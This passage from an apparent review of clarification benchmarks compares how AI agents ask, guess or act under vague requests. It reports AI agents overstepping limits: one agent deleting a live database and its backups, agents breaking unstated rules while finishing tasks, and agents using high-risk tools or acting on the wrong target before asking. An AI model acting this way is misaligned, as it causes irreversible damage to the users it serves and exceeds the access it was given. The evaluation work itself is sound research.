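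A program scores the final table and gives partial credit. As a control, Nan and colleagues ran the same tasks in several messages without the mistakes. The mistakes lowered GLM-4.7's average score by 10% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 12%. The effect was larger on weaker models, and the share of tasks that Qwen3-32B completed perfectly fell by 53%. These are relative decreases, and the models are no longer current.

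These losses can't all be due to missing information. Besides giving vague and wrong instructions, the script adds unnecessary tasks and puts steps in the wrong order, and the published figures combine all four. The corrections also arrive regardless of what the model has done, so if it guesses the meaning of a vague instruction correctly, the next message just confirms the guess. CITBench therefore measures how well a model copes with revised instructions, not how often it corrects a wrong table.

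The same study found that spreading instructions over several messages can help. Splitting a 12-step task into two messages nearly tripled GLM-4.7's score. Laban and colleagues found large losses from splitting instructions, but the two findings are compatible. In their tests, a late detail could change the whole answer, whereas here each message contained complete steps that the model could carry out straight away.

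### Database questions

In database tests, the model writes a query, in a language such as SQL, to retrieve the answer. *PRACTIQ*, an earlier collection, separates ambiguous questions from questions that the database lacks the data to answer. For example, if a company's database has no column for customers' ages, rewording a question about ages won't help. Each conversation has four fixed turns: the user's question, a request for clarification, the user's reply, and an SQL answer with an explanation. For some ambiguous questions, the collection instead contains an answer that covers several readings.

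A fixed conversation always includes a helpful reply, but real users don't always give one. Sarwar, Moghimifar and colleagues (2026) argue in *CLARITY* that earlier tests rely too much on the user to resolve the problem and usually assume that a question is unclear for only one reason. Their framework, from the software company Oracle, automatically generates ambiguous and unanswerable database questions and continues the conversations, and is meant to cover cases where the user's clarification is incomplete. For example, a user might ask for "recent sales" and, when asked about dates, reply "since March". It would still be unclear whether "sales" means revenue or the number of orders, so the model would have to ask again.

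A query can also fail because the model writes bad SQL. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) therefore supplies every important clarification in advance, as if the model had already asked, and keeps only the tasks for which the model then writes a correct query. This check resembles the last step of Poelitz and McKenna's procedure, but by itself it doesn't rule out lucky guesses.

### The missing steps

The next table shows which parts of a full withhold-and-supply test four of the benchmarks include.

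| Benchmark | Same task without the gap | Evidence that each gap matters | User answers questions | User corrects wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| PrepBench | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| ConDABench | No | No | Yes | No |
| CITBench | Yes | No | No | Only on a fixed schedule |

PrepBench includes clear versions of its requests but doesn't let models ask questions about them, so it can't measure how often models would ask a user who had already explained everything. None of the four benchmarks checks whether a model's first answer is wrong, then supplies the missing fact and scores a second answer.

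A tester could add most of these steps to RADAR, because its clean tables still contain the original values. The reviews by Zhang and colleagues already separate rows that a model can repair using the rest of the table from rows that it can't. The repairable rows would be the controls, since a model has no reason to ask about them. For the other rows, a simulated user could supply the original value when the model asks or after it gives a wrong answer.

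Some of these simulated users should not know the value, because real users often won't. In the taxi example, the right average is 6.83 miles if the user supplies the missing distance. If the user doesn't know it, the best answer is 6.15 miles, with a note that this leaves out one ride.

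## Tests on agents that can act before asking

A model that skips a blank cell gives the user a wrong average, but an agent that misunderstands a request may have changed files or deleted data by the time the user notices. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 incident in which an agent was reportedly working on a company's staging environment, a copy of its systems for trying out changes. The instructions did not confine the agent to that copy, and it deleted the live database and its backups.

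Questions are also more expensive, because someone who has handed over an hour's work has probably turned to something else.

An agent can find some missing facts for itself, so a test should separate these from the facts that only the user knows. *iPrefBench* (2026) does this for agents that operate a phone. An agent can infer some of the missing details from the user's history but has to ask about the others. By default, even the best-performing agent asked about only 44.3% of the details that only the user knew.

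### What agents gain from a chance to ask

*LHAW* has 285 versions of agent tasks with details removed, 100 each from MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro and 85 from TheAgentCompany. Five models attempted them (four on SWE-Bench Pro), with and without a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The simulated user has the complete request and a list of the removed details. It answers questions about those details and tells the agent to use its best judgment about everything else.

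The table gives the results for MCP-Atlas in percent, again counting a task as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Complete version | Withheld, could not ask | Withheld, could ask | Recovered share | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 58 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 55 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 48 | 63 |
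| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 43 | 50 |

Claude Opus 4.5 regained 31 of the 53 points it lost, a recovered share of 58%. Of its 31 additional successes, 28 were on the 50 outcome-critical tasks, where the missing detail mattered most.

The three perfect scores probably make recovery look worse than it was. The builders kept only tasks that these three models had solved, so some of the successes may have been lucky. They selected the SWE-Bench Pro tasks in a similar way, and the models used for that selection scored only 88–96% on the complete versions. If Opus 4.5's true success rate on the complete MCP-Atlas tasks were 93%, its recovered share would be 31/46, or 67%.

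*LHAW* also reports the gain per question, which is the rise in the success rate divided by the number of questions. GPT-5.2 asked most often on all three benchmarks, in 81–97% of attempts. It gained least per question on MCP-Atlas and tied with Sonnet 4.5 for the lowest gain on TheAgentCompany. On SWE-Bench Pro it gained most, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of attempts there, and its success rate stayed at 79%.

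A model can achieve a high gain per question by asking very little. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest figure of all on TheAgentCompany, where it asked in 18% of attempts, but its success rate rose by less than 5 points, so testers should report the total gain as well.

A judge model looked for faults in the questions, and the most common was putting several questions in one message. This may not be a fault, since someone who has to stop working to reply may prefer one message with two questions to two interruptions.

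### Users who are waiting and users who are busy

In tests on MCP-Atlas, the same researchers added a note about the user to Sonnet 4.5's instructions. One version said the user was sitting with the agent, waiting to answer, and told the agent not to guess. Another said the user was doing other work but was available. A third said the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. The next table shows how much the average checkpoint score, a measure of partial progress, rose when the agent could ask.

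| Description of the user | Questions in 300 attempts | Gain in checkpoint score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy | 124 | 16.7 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 |
| Working but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

The differences between rows are more useful for deciding how much an agent should ask than the average gain per question, which was higher with the busy user. With no description, the agent asked 62 more questions than with the busy user and gained another 6.6 points. Over 300 attempts, that is about 20 more completed tasks, or one for every three extra questions. With the waiting user, it asked a further 80 questions and gained another 2.3 points, or one completed task for every 12 questions. The first 62 extra questions are probably worth the interruption for most users, but the other 80 make sense only for users who mind interruptions very little. These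 figures come from one model, and the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Sonnet 4.5's use of the tool also depended on what was missing. It used the tool 0.99 times per attempt when the detail was outcome-critical and the user was waiting, but 0.22 times when agents could usually infer the detail and the user was busy. However, the notes included instructions on when to ask as well as a description of the user, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent would adjust for a person's time without such instructions.

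### Unfinished work and broken rules

*AM-Bench* (Huang et al., October 2026) scores completion and compliance separately. A run is complete if the agent produces the required result through the required steps. It is compliant if the agent obeys every rule in the full request, including rules the tester removed. The table shows the results of the 20,160 runs as percentages.

| Unclear part of the request | Completed | Complied | Asked a question |
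|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 98.7 | not compared |
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 13.2 |
| Goal, missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 31.8 |
| Context, ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 11.7 |
| Context, missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 15.6 |
| Constraint, ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 5.8 |
| Constraint, missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 4.9 |

Agents mostly left work unfinished when goals were unclear, but when constraints were unclear, they finished the work and broke the rules. Unclear constraints lowered compliance by an average of 73 points across the ambiguous and missing versions, and completion by only 2. When the constraints were missing, compliance fell by 94 points and completion rose slightly.

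Agents asked least often when they were missing a rule. They can finish a task without knowing the rule, whereas a missing goal soon stops them and gives them a reason to ask. But the 4.7% probably overstates the danger of simply forgetting to mention a rule, because some of these requests, such as the scheduling task described earlier, also encouraged agents to use the forbidden material.

Looking around used many tokens and often didn't help. When the context was ambiguous, agents used 181,000 tokens on average, compared with 107,000 when the request was complete, and completed less than half as many tasks.

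How often a model asked questions depended on the agent software it ran in. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47% of runs with unclear requests when it used NullClaw, but in only 3% when it used OpenClaw. GPT-5.6 Sol asked more often with OpenClaw (19%) than with NullClaw (11%). Testers should therefore name the software when they report how often a model asks.

### Estimating what answers would have gained

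Huang and colleagues used a simple formula to estimate what replies to the agents' questions would have achieved. For each run, let *J* be 1 if the agent completed the task and obeyed the rules, and 0 otherwise. Let *C* be 1 if it asked a question and 0 if it didn't, and let *F* be the same agent's average success on the complete version of that task. The estimated result and the average gain are

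$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1-C)\,J + C\,F, \qquad g = \mathbb{E}\left[J^{\text{clar}} - J\right]$$

The estimated gain was 24.1 points for missing goals but only 3.2 for missing constraints. Agents asked about constraints so rarely that their questions covered only 4.2% of the failures that complete information should have prevented.

The formula assumes that a reply supplies all the missing information and that the agent then works as well as if it had known it from the start. It also does not account for any rule the agent broke before asking.

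*LHAW*'s results suggest that these assumptions are too optimistic. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its attempts on MCP-Atlas, so the formula predicts an average checkpoint score of about 83, close to its 84.7 on complete tasks. With the simulated user's replies, it scored only 62.5, up from 39.7 without questions. That gain of 23 points is about half the predicted 44. The agent may have asked about only some of the missing details, or used the replies badly.

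### Operations that are hard to undo

UnderSpecBench (Ji and colleagues, July 2026) tests whether coding agents check more before deleting something like a live database than before deleting a test file, as a careful person would. It covers 69 kinds of routine work on software systems, such as deleting old branches of code or silencing alerts. Each is worded in 32 ways, for a total of 2,208 requests. The wordings vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its target, and whether the operation affects a contained area or a shared live system where a mistake is hard to undo.

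The agents did not need approval for each action. They acted on 65.5% of requests for contained operations and 64.0% of requests for far-reaching ones, while outright refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0%.

These averages slightly understate the change because they give extra weight to DeepSeek V4, which acted 83% of the time in both cases. Of the other four combinations of model and software, three became 3–5 points less likely to act. The test may also have made the danger hard to see, because only the wording of the request changed, and an agent that inspected the system would have found the same files either way. The models tested, which also included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, now have successors.

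An unclear target had a much larger effect. Of the runs in which the agent acted, 67.9% were fully correct when the request named a unique target, but only 8.6% were when it used a phrase like "the old one" that could refer to several objects. Agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but many still picked a plausible object and acted on it.

Ji and colleagues explain that an unclear target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, such as which of three branches the user means. When a request names a clear target for a dangerous operation, no information is missing. The agent could still ask the user to confirm, but it would have to consider the consequences of the operation as well as the gaps in the request.

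### Requests with false or missing details

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT-BENCH*, added four kinds of fault to requests: an unclear intention, a false premise, a missing or wrong parameter, and ambiguous wording. They tested seven models in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On tasks with operating systems and databases, each kind of fault reduced success by an average of 41–50% relative to the original requests.

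Letting agents ask questions raised success on these tasks by an average of 20 points when a parameter was faulty, but by only 8 when a premise was false. An agent can easily ask for a missing date, but if a user asks it to update a table that doesn't exist, it has to discover the mistake and then contradict the user.

On tasks that used online services, agents did worse when they could ask questions, by about 25 points when the wording was ambiguous. Bao and colleagues found that some agents stopped following the strict format for service requests once they could also write to the user. Others treated technical errors as unclear instructions and gave up. These problems came from how the agents handled the option to ask, so they don't show that the missing information was useless. Three of the seven models did better with the ambiguous wording than with the original, so some of the altered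 requests may not have been faulty enough to matter.

Many agents also asked too late. In the operating-system and database tasks with high-risk tools, agents used such a tool before asking a useful question in over 70% of cases with a false premise or faulty parameter.

Success also varied with the simulated user's personality. It averaged 57% with users who avoided giving details and over 67% with those who were logical or in a hurry, a difference that a test with only cooperative users would not show.

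### Why completion scores reward guessing

Suppose an agent guesses a missing detail correctly with probability *q*. If nobody answers its questions, it completes no tasks when it stops to ask and a share *q* of them when it guesses. A test that scores only completion therefore favours guessing, even if *q* is 1%.

The test can subtract a penalty for harmful guesses. If a correct action earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *H* points and stopping to ask scores 0, guessing is better only if

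$$q - (1-q)H > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{H}{1+H}$$

If a wrong action does as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should guess only when it is more than 50% sure. If the harm is nine times as large as the good, the threshold is 90%.

An agent has more reason to ask questions if a simulated user answers them, because it can then finish the task. But a completion score doesn't measure damage along the way. An agent that deletes the wrong branch, notices, and then deletes the right one is still scored as having completed the task.

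The ranking of agents in UnderSpecBench depends on how runs are scored. DeepSeek V4, running in the program OpenCode, did exactly what the user intended in 36.8% of runs, overstepped (acted on the wrong target or went too far) in 46.3%, and asked in only 1.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Claude Code, did what the user intended in 21.4% of runs, overstepped in 27.0%, and asked in 44.5%. DeepSeek V4 ranks higher if only correct actions count, but Haiku 4.5 ranks higher if a correct action earns 1 point and an overstep loses more than 0.8.

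With a 1-point penalty, DeepSeek V4 scores −9.5 per 100 runs and Haiku 4.5 scores −5.6, both worse than an agent that did nothing. Haiku's score is low partly because nobody answers its questions. If replies led to correct actions for a quarter of those questions, its score would rise to about 5.5.

### Asking before the work begins

A tester can also make the agent ask all its questions before it starts building. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 100 software projects based on real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent gets an incomplete request and questions a simulated client.

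The researchers then use the same conversation for two runs. In one, the agent builds the software, and in the other it answers about five questions on what the client wants. Keeping the runs separate matters because a question such as "Which cancellations qualify for a refund?" could reveal a requirement the agent had missed.

GPT-6 Astra did best of nine models, some only a version or two behind the current ones. Its software passed every test in 67% of projects, and it scored 87.5% on the questions about requirements. Even that score leaves room for many failures, because an agent that understood each of five requirements with an independent probability of 87.5% would understand all five in only about half of projects (0.875⁵ ≈ 0.51).

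Models that understood more requirements also delivered more working software, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two scores. This doesn't prove that better questions led to better software, since a stronger model would probably do well at both. The instructions required the agents to clarify important details, so the test doesn't show whether they would have asked otherwise.

The original conversations between clients and freelancers give some support for asking early. On average, 69% of the requirements that emerged after the initial request came up in the first quarter of the conversation.

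### How often agents ask in real use

Two large studies seem to disagree about how often coding agents stop to ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covered almost 18,000 sessions by open-source developers and found that agents rarely stopped to ask. About 69% of its data also came from Claude Code.

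Both findings can be true, because users don't interrupt often either. They interrupted in 4.5% of turns in *SWE-chat*, so an agent could ask more often than that and still ask rarely. The developers in *SWE-chat* chose to share their sessions, so they may not be typical users.

Many of Claude's stops had little to do with missing facts. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons and found that the most common, at 35% of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Only 13% were to clarify vague or incomplete requests, and 12% were to get missing passwords or access. Of the interruptions by users, 32% were to supply missing technical context or a correction.

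In *SWE-chat*, users also pushed back in 45.7% of turns, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Better questions might have prevented some of this pushback, but an agent can also write bad code from a clear request. Neither study has complete versions of the requests to compare against, so neither can measure asking recall or precision. To estimate recall, researchers would have to read a sample of sessions and mark each point where the agent lacked a fact it needed.

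A wrong assumption can affect a lot of work before the user sees it. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Claude took an average of about ten actions per user message. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

Most mistakes are probably reversible. In the February study, 0.8% of Claude's actions through Anthropic's API appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But at ten actions per message, that rate would mean one irreversible action every 12 or 13 messages. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different products.
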